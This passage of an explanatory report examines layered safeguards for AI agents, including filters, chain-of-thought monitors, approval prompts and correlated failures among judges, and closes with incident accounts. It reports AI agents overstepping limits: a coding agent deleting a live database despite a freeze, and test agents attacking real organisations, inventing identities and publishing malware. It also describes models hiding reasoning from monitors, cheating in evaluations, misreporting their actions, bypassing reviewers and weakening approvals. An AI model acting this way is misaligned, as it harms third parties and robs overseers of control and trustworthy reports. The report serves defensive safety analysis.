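Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An operator whose agent malfunctions faces the same temptation to repair it while it is running. The operator should stop the agent's actions before looking for the cause.

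A rule requiring better controls was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. This matters because many brokers let customers trade through the broker's connection to an exchange, and a customer shouldn't be able to loosen the limits on its own trading.

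The equivalent for an agent would be a payment limit that the operator controls and the application's developer can't change. But Knight's case shows that assigning responsibility to the right company isn't enough. Knight was the broker, so it was responsible for the controls. Its compliance staff had concluded that the controls satisfied the rule, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC brought its first enforcement action under the rule against Knight, after the company had lost the money.

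Exchanges can stop a broker's trading from outside the firm. Nasdaq had offered its members optional limits on orders since 2002, long before Knight's loss, according to an SEC notice (2014). After the loss, BATS, then the third-largest US share exchange, offered all its members order limits and switches to cut off trading, as Fox Business' *BATS rolls out free "kill switch" and other trading risk controls* reports. Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on Kill Switches to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* describes both manual and automatic switches. Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014) reports that Nasdaq planned to cut off firms that breached preset limits.

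An exchange can use such a switch while the firm's own engineers are still looking for the fault, just as a bank can hold payments from a faulty agent. But the switch stops only orders sent to that exchange, so a firm connected to other exchanges could keep trading there. A sudden cut-off may also leave the firm holding shares it was about to sell. These announcements are evidence that exchanges thought an outside stop worthwhile, but they don't show how many losses the switches have prevented.

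### When the hazard can plan

Attackers can also target safety systems. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used malware, later named Triton, to tamper with the plant's safety instrumented system. This system was separate from process control, but the intruders could reach it through the plant's computer network. Their tampering triggered a shutdown, and the attack was discovered as a result. If they had avoided the shutdown, the plant might have kept running without protection that its staff believed it had.

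The furniture maker's payment gate would be an obvious target for the same reason, so it should refuse payments whenever it can't confirm that its program and rules haven't been altered. The Saudi plant benefited from a similar response, because its safety system stopped the process when something was wrong.

Attackers also undermine the arithmetic of layers of protection analysis because, unlike a stuck gauge or a tsunami, they can look for the weakest layer and keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of planted instructions and an attacker sends 100 different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the filter's misses are independent. The attacker can then reuse a version that worked.

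Nuclear security, which deals with thieves and saboteurs, treats layers differently from nuclear safety. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that a site's physical barriers are not independent layers, because detecting or delaying an intruder is useful only if somebody responds. Similarly, if the furniture maker has an alarm, a cap on the rate of payments and a ten-minute hold at the bank, all three may depend on the same clerk to respond. In that case, multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection.

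Even without attackers, the furniture maker would struggle to estimate how often its safeguards fail. Plant engineers can estimate failure rates for valves and gauges from many years of records on similar equipment, though they often round the results to the nearest power of ten. Language models have no comparable record. To be 95% confident that a safeguard misses fewer than 1% of bad invoices, the company would need about 300 test cases without a miss, or about 3,000 for fewer than 0.1%. These figures also assume that the test cases resemble the invoices the company will receive, and an attacker can deliberately send ones that differ.

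A valve design can stay in service for decades, but every safeguard that uses a language model needs new tests when the model changes. The payment gate doesn't use a language model, so its test record and safety case remain valid after a model change.

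## Tests of application-level safeguards

Safeguards that depend on a language model don't have long failure records, so the best evidence about them comes from controlled tests. Researchers typically run a model through hundreds of simulated tasks that contain a planted instruction or a forbidden shortcut, and count how often it follows the instruction or takes the shortcut. Many recent results compare two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI ran some of these tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran others.

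### Trained refusal and instructions

The furniture maker's first safeguard is that the model is trained to ignore instructions hidden in invoices. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported developers' own figures on how often attacks of this kind succeeded against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell slightly over that period, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

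Newer models are much harder to trick with planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that such instructions from the company's automated attacker worked 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against the earlier model, Sol. Gray Swan, a company that develops such attacks, tested both models with a set of 1,810. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

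If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. But the 8.5% is an average over many kinds of harmful action, and some are probably much easier to cause than others. A company whose agent is exposed to one of the easier kinds would face a higher risk than the average.

The weakness is hard to remove through training because of how a language model receives its input. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) points out that the operator's instructions, the user's messages and outside documents often share one context, so the model has to tell instructions from information. If it gets this wrong, it may misuse its legitimate authority even though nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server.

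When the history of a long task outgrows what the model can read at once, some harnesses replace the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out the rule against paying new accounts, the model no longer has that rule.

Instructions can also fail without an attacker when they are ambiguous. AISI placed models in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is planted in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed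 to block this activity, were off, so the figures show how the models behaved without them. A customer's version would have had more protection.

An earlier result from the same evaluation, included in OpenAI's system card, shows how much the wording of an instruction matters. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, perhaps because AISI changed the set-up, the scoring or the model version.

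In OpenAI's own tests, Astra stayed within bounds more often than Sol, the reverse of AISI's results. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In another, the models met ordinary workplace barriers such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

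AISI's result may overstate the danger, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed they were, it might behave better in real deployments. But AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Other models break rules too. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis sometimes broke the rules of a cybersecurity task without being prompted to. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. In other tests, some models have not always complied with instructions to shut down.

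### Input and output filters

A filter is a separate program, often a language model itself, that blocks suspicious inputs to and outputs from the main model. The recent tests reveal much less about filters than about models. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get help the model should refuse) without the filters that customers' requests pass through. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Neither test isolates the filter's contribution. Doing so would require running the same attacks with the filter on and off.

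Filters learn from examples, so unfamiliar inputs are a likely cause of failure. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for the main model, half of the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacking program that the company had kept out of Astra's training. The furniture maker could check a filter in a similar way by asking its vendor for results on attacks that the filter's developers had never seen.

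Average miss rates can also become outdated suddenly. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A filter's published block rate of 99% is a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who has a working universal jailbreak.

Some harmful requests look harmless in isolation. OpenAI notes that in many high-risk conversations no single message reveals what the user intends, so it has added a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A filter that examines each invoice separately can likewise miss warning signs that appear only when several invoices are compared.

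The filter's own training data may also be a weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it respond wrongly to particular prompts. A filter built on a language model could inherit such a fault, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include a prompt that triggers it.

### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

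A monitor can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working through a task), or both. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads both, and inside the company it alerts staff who can stop the work.

To measure how well monitoring works, OpenAI had one model perform tasks and another answer questions about what the first had done. The score is the proportion of bad runs that the monitor flags multiplied by the proportion of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.855, while one that flags every run scores zero.

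Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But they scored lower on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI doesn't regard all of this improvement as real progress. In one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

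OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own reasoning, since a model that does this well might be able to hide something from a monitor. It asked them to follow arbitrary rules while thinking, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This is evidence of an ability and doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

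A monitor also fails when an action takes no written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could still complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. Separate evaluations by AISI suggest that the tasks a model can do without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer. Replacing one account number with another takes very little reasoning, so the furniture maker's monitor might have no reasoning to check before a bad payment.

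In AISI's July tests, too, models often didn't mention their cheating in the chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides for itself how much to write. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI relied instead on a monitor that read both actions and reasoning, and it treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

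In OpenAI's hardest test, models had instructions to do a normal programming job while secretly carrying out an act of sabotage. A monitor designed for the test, with access to everything the model wrote and did, caught almost all of Astra's successful sabotage. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed considerably more, and did worse on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI's production monitor sorts its findings by urgency, and those in the top category alert the security team immediately. Astra had some success in avoiding that category, so a monitor can detect a problem without getting anyone to respond in time.

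OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, lists the model's reduced monitorability among its main points. OpenAI argues that releasing Astra was still reasonable because the model breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, and because the company regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. If later models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

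But part of the evidence for Astra's better behaviour comes from a monitor. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with each model, and a monitor that judged the chain of thought flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 45% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 76, which is hardly an improvement. Astra also did better in tests that count harmful outcomes, so some improvement is probably real, though its size is less certain than the flag counts make it seem.

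Some outside experts worry more about future models. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats parts of the model's internal processing, which lets the model do more work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but hasn't established what does.

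### Human approval prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, but that figure doesn't show how many of the approvals were mistakes. To measure that, a company would have to mix some harmful payment requests in with the ordinary ones, block the harmful payments at a later step, and count how many of the harmful requests its staff approved.

People who review flagged items have good reason to develop a habit of approving them. Suppose the furniture maker receives 2,000 invoices a week and one planted instruction a month. Its filter catches 90% of planted instructions, wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices, and sends everything it flags to a clerk. The clerk sees about 87 false alarms a month and, in most months, one real attack. A clerk who approved every flagged invoice without reading it would be right about 99% of the time. The resulting loss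 of attention is called approval fatigue, and telling the clerk to be careful doesn't change the ratio of false alarms to attacks that causes it.

A company can show people fewer prompts by letting an automatic reviewer handle most of them. Codex's reviewer refused seven of 720 requests in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, but, like a person's approval rate, this doesn't show how many it should have refused. This safeguard also depends on the agent accepting the reviewer's decisions. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to refusals, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a reviewer that the testers had set up poorly. Astra made no such attempts.

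An approval prompt can't prevent a mistake if the agent never asks for approval. OpenAI tested whether models ask in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to pause for the user's approval. The table includes two other models from the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra.

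| Model | Any harmful outcome, without policy | Any harmful outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths for the three older models. Astra was much better than Luna and Terra on transactions without the policy, but only slightly better with it. The policy hardly changed how often Astra disclosed data (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). Because the policy consists of instructions to the model, it can fail in the same ways as other instructions, whereas a hold at the bank doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

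An agent may also ask for permission and then misread the answer. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often requested permission before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's requests would be valuable if a person answered them, but they are of little benefit to a company that runs its agent overnight with automatic replies.

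Agents can also weaken approval for later work. In one of the flagged runs from OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, a user wanted a helper to look for failed software checks every hour. Astra gave the helper broader permissions than it needed and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions.

### From laboratory rates to an operator's risk

These rates don't predict how often the furniture maker's agent will fail, because researchers deliberately choose hard cases. Easy ones would produce too few failures to compare models. AISI's 29.2% shows that Astra can overstep its instructions this way without being asked, so an operator shouldn't treat those instructions as a firm limit. It isn't an estimate of how often Astra would attack somebody in ordinary jobs.

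OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks is closer to everyday use. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's runs. At the same rate, an agent that did 2,000 tasks a week would be flagged for serious misbehaviour about 65 times a year. The furniture maker's number could be much higher or lower, because paying invoices differs from writing software and strangers can send text to the agent.

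Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they would in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly tell tests from real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised the evaluation in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. OpenAI updated its system card on 9 September to say that seeing no failures in its own tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

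The rates also apply to only one version of a model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. The models' safeguards were off and no security staff were defending the network, so the test measured what the models could do, not how often a safeguard would stop them.

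The furniture maker would learn more from a test of its own system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that a test report state what the attacker could do, what behaviour followed, how often it happened and under what conditions, and what harm it would cause. For example, the company might find that an outsider who could only send invoices got the agent to request a payment to an unlisted account in 4 of 500 attempts, with the current model and the filter on. That is 0.8%, but with so few failures, the true rate for these attacks could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2%. The company should therefore set its payment limits as if the rate were 2%.

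## Tests of whether different layers fail on the same cases

If attacks get the furniture maker's agent to request a bad payment up to 2% of the time, the company's losses depend on how many of those requests the next safeguard also lets through. Measuring this requires running the same cases through both safeguards and counting the ones that both miss, because the overlap can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

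### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail on the same inputs. Programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that this was far more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently, and that Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence didn't hold.

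The result fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, published a year earlier, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem adds that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. He also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failures.

All 27 versions were programs people wrote to do the same job, so the experiment didn't test whether a fixed rule and a language model would fail together on fewer cases.

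### Rules and language models checking the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared the failures of five gates, which are safeguards that examine an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. All five assessed the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were labeled as actions a gate should block.

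Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560:

| | Opus catches it | Opus misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku catches it** | 471 | 30 |
| **Haiku misses it** | 30 | 29 |

If the two judges failed independently, they would both miss about six actions, not 29. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation φ (phi), which compares the cases where the gates agree with the cases where they differ:

φ = (29 × 471 − 30 × 30) / √(59 × 501 × 59 × 501) = 0.43

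The numbers under the root are the row and column totals. For two gates with equal miss rates, φ is 1 if they always miss the same actions, 0 if a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, and negative if a miss by one makes a miss by the other less likely.

The rules missed 75 dangerous actions, more than either Haiku or Opus, but Opus missed just seven of the same ones. If their misses were independent, they would share about eight, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is −0.02. The rules and Opus together let through 1.3% of the dangerous actions, compared with 5.2% for Haiku and Opus.

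Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Two independent layers that each missed 10.5% would together miss 1.1%. Haiku and Opus together miss much more than that, so they are equivalent to about 1.3 such layers.

The results depend partly on how to count an action that a gate refers to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if someone stops all 47, but 9.8% if nobody is there to review them. Yang therefore reports every result both ways.

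| Pair | Median φ, referral counts as a catch | Median φ, referral counts as a miss | Equivalent layers, referral counts as a catch | Equivalent layers, referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

All six correlations between judges were statistically significant, but none of the four between the rules and a judge was significant. Changing the counting method reversed five of Yang's other conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most actions. The furniture maker should count a referral as a miss if it is made when no clerk is on duty.

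A gate's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added. Across the four possible panels of three judges, with referrals counted as misses, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the panels had let through, and the fourth judge caught 22. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no more of the actions the panels had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught nine that the panels had let through.

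### How far the gate results reach

Yang used the odds ratio to test whether the rules and the judges fail independently. It compares the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it with the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means no association, and Yang decided before the test to accept anything between 0.5 and 2. Despite the low correlations, none of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which missed only two actions together, the plausible range ran from 0.31 to 10. Yang concludes that the data show no detectable link but don't establish independence.

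The test cases may also have favoured the rules. Both came from the same project, and Yang wrote its technical reports. The project had tuned the rules on the first of three collections of cases and added rules after failures in the second. The rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in the third, which covers areas the default rules weren't meant for, such as cloud accounts and databases. The rules' misses still appeared to overlap less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another, but 87 cases were too few to confirm this.

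Yang therefore tried another team's collection, which had 558 risky commands that all the gates had assessed. Every gate missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the project's own collections. Pairs of judges scored only 0.11 to 0.19. A judge still overlapped less with the rules than with another judge, but by a much smaller margin than on the project's own collections.

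The judges changed during the experiment, too. Yang requested one version of Opus, but an older one answered in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the switch was visible only in the log of which model had replied. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, mostly because an older model replaced the newer one. The judges' misses still overlapped with one another much more than with the rules' misses, so the pattern of overlap was more stable in this experiment than any judge's miss rate.

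The largest gap in the evidence is that no one tried to defeat the gates. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and could then concentrate on getting past the judge. The low overlap was measured on a fixed set of dangerous actions and may not hold for actions designed to pass both gates.

### Seven safeguards under attack

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) did include an attacker that adapts to each safeguard. The researchers protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with seven safeguards and tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. Two of the safeguards look for unusual text, and two are probes that read the model's internal activity. The others are a guard model that classifies requests and answers, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that alters a request in several ways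 and follows the majority response.

In the first version of Alotaibi and colleagues' paper, all fifteen measurable pairs of safeguards failed together more often than chance would predict, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. Yang treats this as the closest earlier measurement and notes that the judges' correlations are of similar size. But Alotaibi and colleagues later disclosed that the attacks on different safeguards in that version used the same sequence of random choices. Two attacks could therefore follow the same course and succeed on the same requests even if the safeguards had nothing in common.

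The revised version uses separate random choices, and the fifteen pairs that don't involve the guard model now have φ between 0.49 and 0.65. The team also attacked the model three times with no safeguards, and the average φ between the successes in those runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards overlapped detectably more than two attacks on the unprotected model did, so the high φ values alone are not evidence that the safeguards share a serious weakness.

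The correlation probably arises because attacks succeed much more often on some requests than on others. Eckhardt and Lee gave a similar explanation for software failures. If attacks get past each of two safeguards 90% of the time on an easy half of the requests and 10% of the time on a hard half, the correlation between the safeguards' failures (φ) is 0.64, even though they fail independently within each half. Comparing only requests of similar difficulty would remove this correlation.

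Alotaibi and colleagues measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average φ from 0.59 to 0.17, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, a more cautious model, difficulty accounted for only 34%, but so few attacks succeeded that the correlations between pairs were too unstable to interpret. Yang found that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined.

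This adjustment helps to explain the overlap but doesn't reduce it. If the furniture maker's filter and monitor both miss the same skilfully written invoice, the company loses the money whether the two checks share a design flaw or the invoice would have fooled almost any reader. The explanation matters when the company chooses a replacement, because if the text was hard to judge, the company has a reason to pick a check that doesn't read text.

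The experiment also provides less evidence about different types of safeguard than a reader might expect from a test of seven. The team gave every safeguard the same 800 attacking prompts, and four safeguards blocked only 0, 0, 7 and 30 of them. Comparing two safeguards that do almost nothing mostly compares the unprotected model with itself. The guard model blocked 786, and its failures correlated little with those of the others because it rarely failed.

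The guard's performance also depended more on the type of attack than any other safeguard's did. The first attack method got past it on 3% of attempts, while a second method got past it on 19% with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A company that had tested the guard only against the first method would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

Alotaibi and colleagues then attacked the safeguards in combination. Separate tests of the six safeguards other than the guard suggested that 47% of attempts would get past all six, but 57% did. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. All seven safeguards together let through 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference too small to be meaningful.

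The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused when tested alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or response that others then examine, so the combination can behave in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

### Nine judges and about two votes

An operator might use judges from several companies to avoid shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

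The average φ between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculates that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

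The estimate of two effective votes doesn't translate directly into two effective payment gates, because these judges voted, whereas a gate can refuse a payment on its own. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even a system that needed only one correct judge would have failed on those items. When the judges all agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so a unanimous approval would be less reassuring than it seems.

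Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, but 71% of the correlation among the seven safeguards. The two figures measure different things, and the studies also measured difficulty differently. Kohli used how much people disagreed about an item, but an item can be clear to people and still mislead every model. Alotaibi and colleagues used the protected model's behavior, which would capture much of what their safeguards had in common.

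Other measurements show that models from different companies share errors. Kohli cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 language models and found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. If two models picked at random from three wrong options, they would match only a third of the time. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. A newer monitor might therefore miss fewer bad payments but share a larger fraction of its misses with the agent.

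Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to test the effect of changing vendors. With referrals counted as misses, the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 judges together were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers, no better than two Anthropic judges. The DeepSeek judge and the rules together were equivalent to 1.83.

### Whether rules and physical controls are more independent

Yang's experiment is direct evidence that a fixed rule can share fewer misses with a language model than a second language model does. But it is only one experiment, and it tested text-matching rules without an attacker. The advantage shrank on another team's cases, and low overlap helps little where the rules miss half of the dangerous actions. The furniture maker still has reason to prefer a rule to a second language model as judge, provided the rule covers the payments the company worries about.

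Greater independence has been argued but not yet measured for controls such as a credential limit, a network block or a hold at the bank. Ghanem argues that checks based on fixed logic or mathematical proof can restore independence for the faults they cover, but he doesn't measure it. Yang's list of mechanisms that nobody has yet tested this way includes gates that limit what an agent is permitted to do.

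The argument is strong for some failures. An attacker can reword an action to get past Yang's rules, but a spending limit blocks a large payment however the invoice is worded. Payments below the limit still go through.

These experiments also miss some kinds of shared failure. They test difficult cases on gates that are switched on and working, so they wouldn't reveal that one administrator's login can disable both the monitor and the payment gate. To find such a weakness, the furniture maker would have to remove each login, server and data source in turn and see which protections stop working.

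Very reliable controls are the hardest to assess, because correlation cannot be calculated for a control that never fails in the test. Alotaibi and colleagues describe measuring effective safeguards this way as an unsolved problem. In the 129 cases in Yang's first collection, no judge missed a dangerous action that the rules also missed, but the true rate of joint misses on such cases could still be as high as about 2%.

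## Incidents in which AI agents passed their limits

Incidents provide some of the missing evidence about infrastructure controls. Several organisations have described in detail how AI agents got past their limits and reached real people, companies and governments. In some cases, the application-level safeguards were the only protection. In others, there was also a barrier at a lower layer, but it was misconfigured, the agents found a way around it, or people reacted too late.

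### Agents with nothing beneath their instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

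The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's login evidently allowed it to delete live data. The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the records, but he recovered them with Replit's rollback function. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. If an agent has no login for the live database, ignoring a freeze can damage only the development copy. The case also gives operators a reason to test their backups themselves instead of relying on an agent's account of them.

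A year later, AISI deliberately left out a barrier when it compared seven models on two simulated company networks. According to its *Incident Report*, it gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and didn't tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it.

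Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. These rates aren't directly comparable, because most of the actions were part of one connected series, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. In other runs, agents overstepped their limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

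The maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems, and the testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These steps cut the agents off at the host, the network and the model service.

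AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident isn't evidence that the sandbox was strong. An agent with internet access could act against strangers without leaving the sandbox.

### A barrier left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. Anthropic believed that the models had no internet access and told them so in their prompts. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, the machines were connected to the internet, and models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

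The prompt made the mistake in the network settings worse by telling the models they were offline, which led them to mistake the real systems they found for part of the simulation. A model's reluctance to attack a real company could have served as a second safeguard, but it depended on the model knowing which companies were real. Anthropic's false belief that the models were offline therefore weakened both layers.

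One test used a fictional company with the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

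The third case involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without prompting when it concluded that the target was real, but by then it had already broken in. Anthropic considers the three cases consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that they weren't a controlled comparison.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

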